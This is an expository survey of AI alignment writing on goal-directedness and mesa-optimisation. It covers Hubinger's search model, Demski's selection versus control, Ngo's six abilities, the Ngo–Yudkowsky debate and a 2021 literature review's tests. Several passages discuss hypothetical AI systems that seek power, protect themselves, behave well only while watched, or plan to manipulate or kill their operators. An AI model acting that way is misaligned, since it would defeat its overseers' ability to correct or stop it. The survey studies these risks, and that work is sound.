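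Hubinger and colleagues also had a reason to expect search. They measured optimisation in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and producing a network capable of x bits of search uses up f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning the network's ready-made responses. If there are N situations that each require completely different behaviour, this tuning has to be divided among them, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. The optimisation available in each situation is then:

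(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search requires 50 bits of training, so training can produce at most 20 bits of search. With 10 situations, a network that does no searching gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits in each, while one that relies entirely on search gets 20. With 100 situations, the first network gets only 10 bits in each and the second still gets 20, so search does better when the environment is varied enough.

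"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) presents a toy model of how training divides its effort between producing a network that searches and tuning the network's responses to each type of situation. The paper acknowledges that many of the model's assumptions are questionable. The model treats situations as separate, for example, but real situations overlap, so tuning for one often helps with another. According to the paper, a penalty on running time would probably favour ready-made responses, because a network that searches has to repeat the work every time it acts. Kosoy faced the same trade-off between search and ready-made responses.

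### What counts as explicit

Ngo asked in 2020 what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, had already argued that people don't fit the definition of a mesa-optimiser, although they are the standard example. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet some decide not to have children. But Barnett thought that people usually consider at most three or four options when making a decision, and that the heuristics suggesting those options contribute more to the decision than the comparison between them. He saw little reason to believe that the brain makes this comparison using an explicit objective function.

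One commenter answered that the 9/11 attackers, for example, must have searched for plans that served an explicit objective, and asked why a function stored in the connections of a neural network shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett replied that a representation is explicit only if its content is easy to extract, and predicted that nobody would easily extract a consistent reward function from a brain. On this reading, whether a system is an optimiser depends partly on the examiner's tools, although the criterion was supposed to concern only the system's internal structure. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI avoids this difficulty by not requiring an explicit objective.

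Another commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that people do sometimes optimise explicitly, for instance to get out of debt, and argued that a system can be dangerous even if it only sometimes does so. In an example with three prisoners, Alice thinks about nothing except escaping. Carol reads and talks to her friends, but would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security and each is 90% reliable, Carol has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding them all open. Bob, like Alice, will eventually arrange for all five to fail at once, though he will take longer.

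On this view, the test is whether explicit optimisation for a bad goal explains any appreciable part of what a system does. The concept can then still be useful even if most human behaviour is habit or impulse. But the example doesn't answer Ngo's question, because someone still has to say which part of Bob's brain contains the objective.

### Harm without search

Barnett (2020) also thought that a system could generalise badly without searching for anything. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated lunar lander whose landing pads are always red during training, although the pads are actually marked by a flag on either side. The trained lander might follow three rules. If there is red ground to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if the red ground is to the right, it swaps the settings; and if the red ground is directly below, it runs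 both at 35%. On a moon with a blue pad and a red crater, this lander would land smoothly in the crater.

Hubinger replied that this is just optimisation for an objective that has different cases, and that the cases would be easy to read with interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings. Barnett compared the lander to a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent a function that this person maximises, but one can do the same for a calculator by writing out its source code. Barnett's argument is stronger, because the lander never compares one option with another and so fails the 2019 definition, and because calling its rules an objective brings back the problem Shah had identified in utility functions.

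Hubinger also replied that a system capable enough to be seriously dangerous would still need search, though he was quite uncertain about this. Barnett imagined a much more capable agent, still controlled by the same kind of rules, that could call subroutines to prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines would search, but the harm would come from the rules that decide when to use them, so someone who read the searches' objectives would see nothing wrong.

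Neither of them had evidence about how much a system can do without search. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played complex video games at a high level, had no built-in search, but in 2020 nobody knew whether they had learned to search internally. Researchers have since looked for search inside trained networks.

Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the 2019 sense, but still expected them to be capable of pursuing the wrong goals. He noted that solutions often depend on the definition, even though the argument for risk doesn't. For example, a tool that finds a network's explicit objective is a promising safeguard if the network has one, but would be useless on the lander, which has none.

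One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed, in a comment on Barnett's earlier post. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that their goals generally differ from what training rewarded. The latter claim makes sense even if one ascribes goals from the intentional stance. Hubinger and colleagues had already written, in a footnote to the original paper, that their real worry was optimisation toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for such optimisation.

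### Demski on selection and control

Ngo's other complaint was that the definition does not distinguish gradient descent from a person making plans. Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. It searches a space of possible parameters using an explicit measure of error, so it is an optimiser under the definition. Hubinger and colleagues accepted this and gave learning algorithms as an example of optimisers. But gradient descent doesn't consider what would happen in the world if someone stopped it, whereas a person with a plan might consider the effects of being stopped.

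Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that people use "optimisation" for two things. A selection process can try any of its options and evaluate each one, and only its final choice matters. Training a network works like this, because bad settings along the way do no harm. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile steers along a single path using what its sensors detect, and each turn affects which turns remain possible.

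The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing alternatives, and a plant does something similar in a far more complicated way, with no apparent representation of a target. Demski's missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but if it steers by a formula, it isn't searching and has no goal in the 2019 sense. A chess program is also a controller, because every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching, so it does have a goal in this sense. Demski agreed that such a system is clearly agent-like, but thought that systems become agent-like at some earlier stage.

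Selection and control often occur together. Evolution and machine learning are selection processes that can produce controllers. A good search algorithm also has to behave like a controller when choosing which option to evaluate next, because it can't recover the computing time each evaluation takes.

A controller that contains a search runs it on a model of the world, so its success depends on how well the model matches the world. A chess program with a mistake in its rules, for example, could search well and still lose every game. One commenter denied that internal search is a special case of successfully steering the world, since a system with a bad enough model might search constantly and achieve nothing.

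Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact and found none satisfactory. One was that only the end result matters in selection, while a control process has to do acceptably well throughout. But natural selection is clearly a selection process, and it never reaches a final result. Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that a game-playing program needs both kinds of analysis.

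Search is harder to use as the criterion for goal-directedness because it includes gradient descent and excludes controllers that might be powerful and badly misaligned, although Demski thought that a controller without search would be less likely to plan a betrayal in advance. Adding controllers would broaden the definition, but the criterion would no longer be purely mechanistic, because whether something is a good controller depends on what it achieves, regardless of its internal structure.

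### Xu on separating the goal from the pursuit

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), Mark Xu, who worked with Hubinger, tried to explain how the mechanistic and behavioural criteria are related. Xu began with an analogy to finite automata, which are simple machines from computer science that read a string of symbols, move between a fixed number of states and accept or reject the string. Each symbol leads to exactly one next state in a deterministic automaton but may lead to several in a nondeterministic one, which accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state.

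Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent may be much larger. Suppose a machine must accept strings of a's and b's in which the tenth letter from the end is an a. A nondeterministic machine can do this with 11 states, by guessing which a is tenth from the end and then counting nine more letters. A deterministic machine has to keep track of the last ten letters, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

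Xu would call the machine built with 1,024 states deterministic by mechanism but nondeterministic by behaviour, because a nondeterministic machine is the simpler description of what it accepts. Likewise, a program that always gets out of mazes may be using a good collection of heuristics or searching systematically through the paths. "It wants to get out" may be the best short description of what both programs do, but only the one that searches contains anything that looks like the pursuit of a goal.

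Xu considers a system mechanistically goal-directed roughly to the extent that one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The goal should be fairly compact, and describing the system this way should help predict its internal structure. The optimisation process should work in a wide range of environments and pursue the goal efficiently.

Xu adapted these conditions from the behavioural ones in the 2021 literature review, but dropped the condition that a goal-directed system looks far ahead. Two systems might differ only in their discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its value, and with 0.999 it keeps about 90%. Xu considered the system with the higher factor more dangerous but no more goal-directed.

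Xu conjectured that systems with goal-directed behaviour will also have goal-directed mechanisms, given assumptions such as a complicated enough goal and a varied enough environment. If the conjecture is right, we can infer from a system's behaviour that it contains an objective. But Xu offered no proof, and listed as an open question how much optimisation can be done in advance and stored in heuristics. Barnett's lander would be a counterexample if the conjecture covered simple environments.

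The goal may also be hard to separate out in systems that do search. In the exchange about the lander, Hubinger said he was more worried about an agent whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimisation, as seems to happen in humans. A person who takes up running to lose weight may come to care about running and then plan their life around races. Such a system may have no fixed component identifiable as the goal.

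### Ngo on goals made of concepts

Ngo proposed in 2020 that an agent's goals are built from the agent's own concepts, which may refer to outcomes in the world, rules of conduct, or the agent's own thinking. For example, someone who wants to be cooperative is often thinking about what kinds of action to take and how to choose them, as well as about results. Ngo's proposal can therefore describe people who care about keeping promises, which was a problem for utility functions over states.

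It also gives a different account of what happens to a goal in new circumstances. As an agent's concepts adjust to unfamiliar things, the goals that use those concepts adjust too. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes to the corresponding objects in the real world. An agent that was always rewarded for gathering resources might acquire the goal of gathering as many as possible, even on a scale it never encountered in training.

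But a goal can also stay small in scope. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives. Hardly anyone does this, and Ngo thought saving money was only part of the reason. People think of what they are doing as "getting a coffee", and maximising the probability of having one doesn't occur to them. An AI system might represent its goals in the same way.

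Ngo wrote that predicting behaviour from such goals would require knowing which concepts an agent will have, how they will generalise and how the agent will reason about them. In Hubinger's maze, that would include knowing whether the network has separate concepts of the exit and the green arrow. If it has never seen one without the other, it may have a single concept covering both, and so no definite preference between them until something separates them. Ngo admitted that the task looked intractable, since even human reasoning can reach extreme and unpredictable conclusions. People also can't fully examine their own concepts by introspection.

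Adam Shimi asked whether Ngo's account still described a utility function, but one that groups outcomes the agent's concepts treat as the same. Ngo liked the idea of grouping but didn't know whether it would fit every possible concept, and he thought that talk of utility functions would give an illusion of mathematical transparency. Shimi also suspected that the account still had the difficulty about explicit representation, in a less visible form. Ngo answered that it relies on a system representing the values of its choices rather than an objective function, though he didn't know how much of an improvement that was.

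## Criteria based on planning: Ngo's six abilities

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo tried to describe the kind of thinking that would lead an AI system to seek power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Ngo first distinguished what a system is good at from its goals. Evolution gave insects the instincts to keep complicated societies going, but no insect is trying to do this. Similarly, a trading program that doesn't understand how the stock market affects society might still gain great influence, which could make it dangerous even though it wouldn't be seeking power.

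A system that seeks power as a means to something else has to recognize that power would help and act on this. Ngo listed six abilities that this kind of goal-directedness involves: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Each comes in degrees, and a system can be high in one and low in another. Ngo called the list a good starting point and did not claim it was precise or complete. He later told Adam Shimi that a system counts as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the six.

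### What each ability involves

Ngo described what a system would look like without each ability but gave no tests for the abilities. Tests are easier to devise for a particular system, such as an AI model that runs a warehouse.

Self-awareness means a system's understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Suppose suppliers raise their prices whenever the warehouse system forecasts high demand. If the system allows for this before it publishes a forecast, it has some self-awareness. A system that learned only from abstract, third-person data might have an excellent model of the world that leaves out the system itself. Ngo thought this could be true of an advanced language model or physics model. *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a point-by-point reply to Ngo, accepts this but adds that a system that learns by experimenting will encounter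 the effects of its own outputs, so its training will favour some self-modelling.

A system with the planning ability considers many possible courses of action, including long ones. We could test for it by closing the warehouse's usual supply route and seeing whether the system finds a replacement that combines steps in a way it has never seen. A very intelligent system might still consider only a few kinds of plans. For example, a question-answering system might always solve one sub-problem and then the next. People also restrict themselves when they consider only what they have seen others do. Shimi doubted that such limits make a system less goal-directed, since they may only make a deceptive plan harder to carry out. Ngo replied that they are one contributing factor.

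Ngo used "consequentialism" for systems whose preferences between actions depend mainly on what the actions lead to, whereas philosophers use it for the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Outcome devaluation, the test Adams and Dickinson used on rats, checks for something close to Ngo's sense. A capable system could instead follow rules, as people do when they keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone. One reader added that people also act from habit, instinct and imitation. The *Commentary* warns that a system that follows rules may still be consequentialist, because it may have learned that a rule gives better results than working out the consequences each time. To tell the difference, we would have to watch what the system does when the rule stops giving good results.

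Scale means that effects far away or far in the future influence a system's choices. Ngo explained that differences in expected long-term outcomes need to change the system's current actions only some of the time. A warehouse system with this ability might pay for repairs this month to prevent a breakdown next year. One that chose actions only for their effect on today's deliveries would let the machines wear out, even if it could predict the breakdown.

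A coherent system is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best. Someone who diets in the morning and eats cake in the evening is not very coherent, and neither is someone whose goals change every week. The warehouse system would have the same problem if one part kept ordering stock that another part kept sending back. Shimi worried that this ability would require a system to keep one goal forever. Ngo answered that the goal need not be permanent but should last more than a few minutes.

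Flexibility means changing one's plans when circumstances change. Ngo called the opposite "sphexish", after the digger wasp Sphex, which leaves its paralysed prey outside its burrow while it inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and may do so dozens of times. An AI system might be inflexible because its first plan was usually good enough during training, or because it is carrying out a plan that many other systems helped to make and cannot rethink it alone. Interrupting a system halfway through a task would show whether it is flexible, much as Flint proposed for optimising systems.

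### From calculators to AGI

Ngo applied the list to several systems. A calculator probably has none of the abilities. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a small extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, and it may have slight traces of the others. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. AGI as traditionally imagined has all six abilities, which would make it capable of seeking power as a means to its goals.

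Ngo thought that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, could lack either planning or consequentialism. The *Commentary* disagrees about very capable oracles. If someone asks how to cure a disease within ten years, the oracle may have to plan on that person's behalf, even if it never acts on the plan.

Having all six abilities doesn't make a system dangerous by itself. Ngo gave the example of a highly goal-directed AI that might never try to gain influence because it wants to remain subordinate to humans. According to the *Commentary*, even this goal could lead the AI to seek power, since it might try to bring about a world in which its subordination was guaranteed. Conversely, a system that wants power for its own sake could seek it with few of the six abilities.

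### Why alignment writers ask for long horizons

Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require goals to be long-term. "It wants to win" predicts a chess computer's moves just as well in a one-minute game. Neuroscientists don't require long-term goals either. *Optimal planning to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as simulating future choices and their consequences, which a person can do by thinking two moves ahead. Psychologists also call the behaviour of the rats that pressed a lever for pellets goal-directed, although the pellets were only seconds away.

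Alignment writers ask for more because they want to explain a particular danger, which Shah described in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* as very intelligent systems making long-term plans for slightly wrong goals. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes the four premises of Ngo's argument, including that AIs will be "autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals". Without this premise, the argument from instrumental convergence is much weaker, because gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit.

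Suppose a system makes 100 paperclips a day, but could stop for 10 days to build a second machine and then make 200 a day. Over T days, it makes 100T paperclips without the second machine and 200(T − 10) with it, so building the machine is better only if T is greater than 20. A system that cares only about the coming week will never build it, while one that cares about the coming year will, since it would make 71,000 paperclips instead of 36,500. Similarly, a system has reason to make money, or to prevent people from switching it off next month, only if it cares about a long enough period.

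Ngo included scale, which covers the long horizon that Xu left out, because Ngo was defining the traits that turn instrumental convergence into a threat. The horizon matters a great deal for that purpose.

The breadth of options a system considers also matters. A chess program can look many moves ahead, but it considers only legal moves. A commenter on *How would a language model become goal-directed* reports the view that chess engines are already consequentialist in a sense, and that the dangerous kind of consequentialism treats anything in the world as a possible means.

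Several proposals for safer AI would keep the AI's planning horizon short. Paul Christiano proposed act-based agents, which choose each action according to what their user would want them to do at that moment. Such an agent could help with a ten-year project, but the user would do the long-term planning. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists "act-based" as the opposite of "goal-directed", with a question mark. The doubt seems justified, since an agent could treat its user's approval as a goal.

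Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate results. If one action is worth 5 now and nothing later, and another is worth 3 now and 100 later, it teaches a system to choose the first. Such a system would have no reason to build a second paperclip machine if the benefit came only later.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might design a bridge while others check the design and order the steel. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, although none would pursue anything beyond its own task. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* leaves open whether advanced AI will be agentic by default. Its scenarios range from existential catastrophe as the default outcome to advanced AI systems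 that are more like tools than agents. Ngo pointed out that a group of specialised systems could be much more goal-directed than any of its members. He saw this as an advantage because people might be able to use some members safely without the rest. But it also means that checking each of Drexler's services separately would not be enough.

Training an AI on short tasks may still give it long-term goals. Ngo expected training tasks to be smaller and shorter than many of the real tasks we care about, so training wouldn't directly select for large-scale goals. But evolution didn't select people for caring about distant continents or future centuries either, and some people now devote their lives to them. Ngo also expected researchers to deliberately encourage longer time horizons, because an AI that runs a company has to weigh consequences over years or decades.

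He was much less sure that goals would expand in this way by default. One reader asked about a thought experiment in which people give an AI the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into computers. Ngo replied that this leaves out what it means to give an AI a goal. If training rewards a system for solving maths problems but never gives it a chance to seize resources, it might learn to want to solve problems by any means possible, or only by thinking.

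Ngo compared this to wanting to put a cup on a table. If he had to bring about world peace first, he would give up on the cup. He concluded that "large-scale" describes how an agent thinks about a goal as well as the goal itself. Another reader preferred to say that the system that seizes resources has more agency than the one that only thinks, but the same goal. On either description, we can't determine which system we have from what training rewarded.

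### Systems that resemble a planner

Ngo's list describes a system that actually compares plans. Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo gave a broader definition in *P₂B* (2021). Their central example of planning is an algorithm that imagines the expected consequences of each action, evaluates them and picks the action with the best consequences. They also count anything relevantly similar as planning. A planner may use rules of thumb to decide when to calculate and when not to, as long as the results are similar in some relevant class of environments. In a footnote, they allow for a system that consists entirely of rules of thumb.

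A delivery driver might compare routes every morning at first, and after a year know which one to take on a rainy Monday. The experienced driver is still a planner under this definition. But Kumar and Kokotajlo thought replacing calculation with rules of thumb generally makes a system more brittle, so it behaves like a planner in fewer environments. If the city closes a bridge, a driver with only the rules may not know what to do.

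P₂B stands for "Plan to P₂B Better". Kumar and Kokotajlo argue that the familiar instrumental goals are all ways of getting more or better planning toward one's goal. A planner that protects itself ensures that a planner with its goal continues to exist, and one that gathers resources gives itself better options later. Even looking up from a phone while walking is an example, because it gives the walker better information about when to reach for the door handle.

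One commenter objected that a table listing the best action for every situation couldn't get better at planning, yet its policy might still seek power. Another replied that the table counts as a planner, because the definition only requires acting like one. If so, the criterion is mostly behavioural, and Kumar and Kokotajlo acknowledged that their definition of an agent would resemble Dennett's intentional stance. The criterion also depends on which environments we consider relevant. For example, Barnett's lunar lander behaves like a planner trying to reach the landing pad as long as every pad is red.

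### Ngo and Yudkowsky on the search for plans

In written chats from September 2021, published online that November, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how closely intelligence and goal-directedness are connected. Ngo thought AI could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less agentic. For instance, it might prove theorems far beyond human ability without having any goals about the real world.

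Yudkowsky agreed that this was plausible for theorems, but expected most other useful work to require ways of solving problems that would also help a system take over the world. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars. One could in principle build a system that can drive only red cars, but ordinary training would produce one that can drive blue cars too.

Ngo asked whether writing a poem counts as planning if the poet thinks only a few words ahead. Yudkowsky replied that planning is just one way to succeed at search, and that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" when the search is strong enough. He imagined a time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, so it can't be self-aware or weigh up plans as Ngo's list requires. But if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them.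 Yudkowsky thought those actions are dangerous because they work, and that any sufficiently powerful way of finding actions that work could find them too.

Ngo then proposed a system that plans only for hypothetical situations. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it writes a plan for getting from one to the other. Ngo said that the system reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose its own output as a way of achieving anything. Yudkowsky granted that such a system might be somewhat safer, though still dangerous. If someone describes the real world to it as a hypothetical situation, it will produce plans for the real world without any change to how it works.

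Soares summarised part of Yudkowsky's argument as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". For example, a start-up plan that made the founder rich almost every time, whatever the competition did, would have to contain ways of getting back on course when something went wrong, whether a person, an AI or a time machine produced it. The worry is that a plan this robust may also contain ways of overcoming people's attempts to stop it.

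Ngo thought that we could infer little from this about the first systems to surpass humans. He asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. Ngo also observed that people depart from consequentialism in many ways, partly because of the cultures they grow up in, and saw no reason why early AGI couldn't do the same. He accused Yudkowsky of relying too much on one very abstract idea.

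Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that can force the world into a particular outcome despite opposition. Ngo's six abilities are more useful for comparing systems that can't yet plan this way. Soares suspected that their disagreement was largely about how much AI could achieve without such plans.

### Will training produce the six abilities?

Ngo argued that the six abilities don't come automatically with intelligence, and a system will develop them only if its training selects for them. The human visual system does very useful processing but isn't very goal-directed in its own right. Ngo could imagine language models that answer questions no human can and still have none of the six abilities. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find most difficult are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. If the paradox holds here, it may be easier to build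 AI that does scientific research than AI with goals and desires.

In the debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined an AI that learns to run experiments lasting a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training required long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) had later processed passages of about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold increase surprising, but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

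There are also reasons to expect training to produce these abilities. Humans became intelligent by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and an AI trained in a similar environment would do better by considering the long-term effects of its actions. Competition with other agents would reward it for adapting its plans, although interactions among humans also led to altruism. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo added that memorised rules of thumb can be enough for a narrow task, but not for acting coherently over weeks or months. Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles to a long-term plan must contain something that steers the world toward particular states, though the degree to which it does so varies.

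Ngo also expected economic pressure to favour goal-directed systems, because they can work out how to do things that nobody trained them to do. Even if an oracle has no goals, someone can connect it to a system that has them. The *Commentary* gives the example of a mediocre trading AI that queries a superintelligent oracle about how to make the most money.

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 support the economic argument most clearly. Companies have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, for much the reason Ngo gave. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains that users often can't specify every step of a task in advance, so it helps to give the system the end goal and leave the sub-goals to it.

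The agents also provide some evidence that goal-directedness requires its own training. Language models could answer a wide range of questions before they could act reliably. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) reported that on BALROG, a difficult benchmark for agents, models that reasoned before acting had so far done only slightly better than models that chose their next action immediately. The paper treats deciding when to plan as a separate problem, because planning takes computing time. But developers now train models specifically to act as agents, so we can't infer from recent agents whether their abilities would have appeared without such training.

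Ngo's argument that small-scale goals will generalise to large scales is harder to test this way. An agent that works on a piece of software for a day without losing track shows planning, coherence and flexibility, but it may care about nothing beyond the task, like one of Drexler's services. An agent would show evidence of scale if it did its assigned task less well in order to achieve something after the task was over.

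## Where the criteria agree and disagree: the five tests of the 2021 literature review

By the end of 2020, alignment writers had criteria based on behaviour, internal structure and planning, but no agreed way to choose between them. In January 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review to help with that choice. They collected earlier writers' assumptions about goal-directedness, mostly from AI alignment but also from philosophy and neuroscience, and turned each common intuition into a test for definitions.

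"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" takes from Vanessa Kosoy the idea that intuitions do for philosophy what experimental data do for science. A definition should agree with them in simple and obvious cases unless there is a good reason not to. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman didn't necessarily share all the intuitions they collected. Shimi later stressed that the tests came from the literature and were meant to force a discussion.

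### The five tests

A definition fails the test of restricted goals if it lets every utility function count as a goal. This rules out defining goal-directedness as maximising some utility function, a definition that Shah's twitching robot satisfies. A definition can pass by allowing only some utility functions, or by building goals from something else, such as the system's own concepts. One suggested restriction is to count only utility functions for which the system's choice among its available actions systematically affects its expected utility. This would exclude a function that gives every outcome the same value.

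To pass the explainability test, a definition of goal-directedness must provide a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical one. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a footballer scoring the winning goal. Newton's laws are the simplest explanation of the ball's flight, but the player is easier to explain as someone who wants to score. A definition that made the ball as goal-directed as the player would therefore fail the test.

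Under the generalisation test, a more goal-directed system should be better at adapting when its surroundings change. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found nobody who disputed this for reasonably competent systems. The test rules out definitions that would count a habit as goal-directed, such as the lever-pressing of the rats that had earned 500 pellets.

Under the far-sightedness test, a more goal-directed system should consider longer timescales. A definition fails the test if it gives the same score to a program that considers only the next second and one that plans for decades. "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" found this requirement only in alignment writing, and suggested that it probably came from the risks that alignment writers study.

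The last test concerns competence, which the review divides into how much a system can accomplish, such as the range of opponents a chess player can beat, and how efficiently it does so, such as how few moves the player needs. Goal-directedness should increase with efficiency but require only enough accomplishment to make the goal recognizable. A definition therefore fails the test if it excludes a beginner for losing most games, since the beginner still wants to win.

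The 2021 literature review itself raised a doubt about efficiency, using Jessica Taylor's proposal for quantilisers. A quantiliser ranks its actions by utility and picks at random from a top fraction of them. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely plans for running a paperclip factory, and the best-scoring plan turns the whole planet into paperclips. If it picks from the top 10%, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing that plan. It gives up some efficiency but will probably still make plenty of paperclips. Efficiency may therefore have more to do with how dangerous a system is than with whether it has a goal. Xu took the same view of far-sightedness.

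They didn't include self-awareness, because Ngo was the only author they found who required it for goal-directedness.

### How four proposals scored

Shimi, Campolo and Collman applied the tests to four accounts of goal-directedness: Dennett's intentional stance, a version of that stance that uses expected utility, Ngo's six abilities, and Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence. They discussed the expected-utility version only on the first test and otherwise treated it as a refinement of the intentional stance.

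| Test | Intentional stance | Utility-based version | Ngo's six abilities | Kosoy's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Fails: relies on the everyday idea of a desire | Passes if the utility function has to be simple | Unclear: nobody can yet formalise a system's concepts | No explicit verdict: a goal is a utility function with a prior |
| Explainability | Passes by definition | Same as the intentional stance | Passes: also helps predict the mechanism | Passes only for an infinite score |
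| Generalisation | Passes: beliefs adjust to new surroundings | Same as the intentional stance | Passes if the system is competent | Passes |
| Far-sightedness | Not required | Same as the intentional stance | Passes: "scale" requires it | Not required |
| Efficiency, with minimal accomplishment | Passes | Same as the intentional stance | Passes | Passes |
| Main remaining problem | No measure of what makes an explanation better | No agreed measure of simplicity | Gives less help in predicting behaviour | Too compressed to judge fully yet |

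The missing measure matters because people see goals easily. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, only picked out keywords and turned users' statements into questions, but some users quickly became attached to it. Anyone who argues that these users were wrong to take the intentional stance has to specify how much better the stance's predictions would need to be to justify taking it.

Kosoy's definition has trouble with explainability because a finite score sets only a lower limit on how complicated a policy is. Suppose two programs win a game equally often, but the second also makes thousands of strange moves that never affect the result. Both get the same score for the goal of winning, because the score depends on how long a program has to be to win that often. But knowing that goal helps much less in predicting the second program's moves.

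"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" judges the utility-based version and Kosoy's definition the most promising. Neither requires far-sightedness, and Ngo's proposal, the only one that does, is not one of the two. The test results alone don't explain this choice, which seems to have depended more on whether a proposal was formal. Another point in favour of the utility-based version was that Orseau and colleagues had already used it to identify agents in a toy world.

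Shah rated the utility-based version more favorably in his newsletter summary, writing that it does well on all five tests. This is hard to accept for far-sightedness, since a very simple utility function can count only what happens in the next minute.

Ngo defended his list's focus on how goal-directedness arises, which the 2021 literature review had criticised. He argued that nobody had an AGI to observe, so any forecast about one had to start from how people would train it. He added that a deceptive system could behave well while people were watching, and that if a system did turn out to be dangerous, its developers would need to know which part of the training to change. Shimi agreed that training mattered but first wanted a definition that people could check by examining a system's internal workings. Ngo thought researchers had to work on the definition and study training together, using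 examples to correct the definition.

### Four test cases

The next table applies the three kinds of criteria to the same four systems. The verdicts are this report's, not the 2021 review's, and some of the people who proposed the criteria might disagree with them. The mechanistic column uses the 2019 definition of an optimiser, and the planning column uses Ngo's six abilities. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. The lookup table lists the move AlphaZero would make in every possible chess position, which is far more than anyone could store.

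| System | Behaviour | Internal structure | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | No | No |
| Growing tree | Recovers from damage, but ascribing goals adds little to prediction | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Lookup table copying AlphaZero | Yes under the usual rules, no if they change | No | No |

The thermostat is again a borderline case on behaviour, and it fails the other two criteria because it never compares actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which requires an agent to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, lists the thermostat as having no such model. The thermostat works without one because its designers understood how heaters affect rooms.

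The behavioural criteria disagree about the tree. Flint's criterion counts it as goal-directed. Dennett's approach gives less support for doing so, because "it wants light" and "the shaded side grows faster" both predict that a stem will bend toward a window. The tree fails the other two criteria for the same reason the thermostat does.

Flint never claimed that every optimising system has goals. Shimi, Campolo and Collman added that some systems with goals aren't optimising systems, because they are too incompetent to reach their targets reliably. The three also found no simple relation between goal-directedness and internal search. Dennett counts thermostats as goal-directed even though they don't search, while Hubinger and colleagues require search. Treating either concept as part of the other would therefore mean rejecting half the literature.

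AlphaZero comes closest to meeting all the criteria. Within a game, it plans by searching through possible continuations, favors those more likely to end in a win, and revises its plans after each reply. But it lacks self-awareness, because it has no model of itself as a program running on a computer, and scale, because nothing after the end of the game affects its choices. These two abilities would matter most if it were to resist being switched off.

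The criteria disagree most clearly about the lookup table. Under the usual rules it plays exactly as AlphaZero does, so both get the same score under Kosoy's definition. Shimi would also call them equally goal-directed if they behaved identically in every environment. The mechanistic criterion separates them, because all the searching took place before anyone filled in the table. Shah also wanted to exclude cases like this, writing in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that a system isn't goal-directed if it only seems so because it is looking at another agent.

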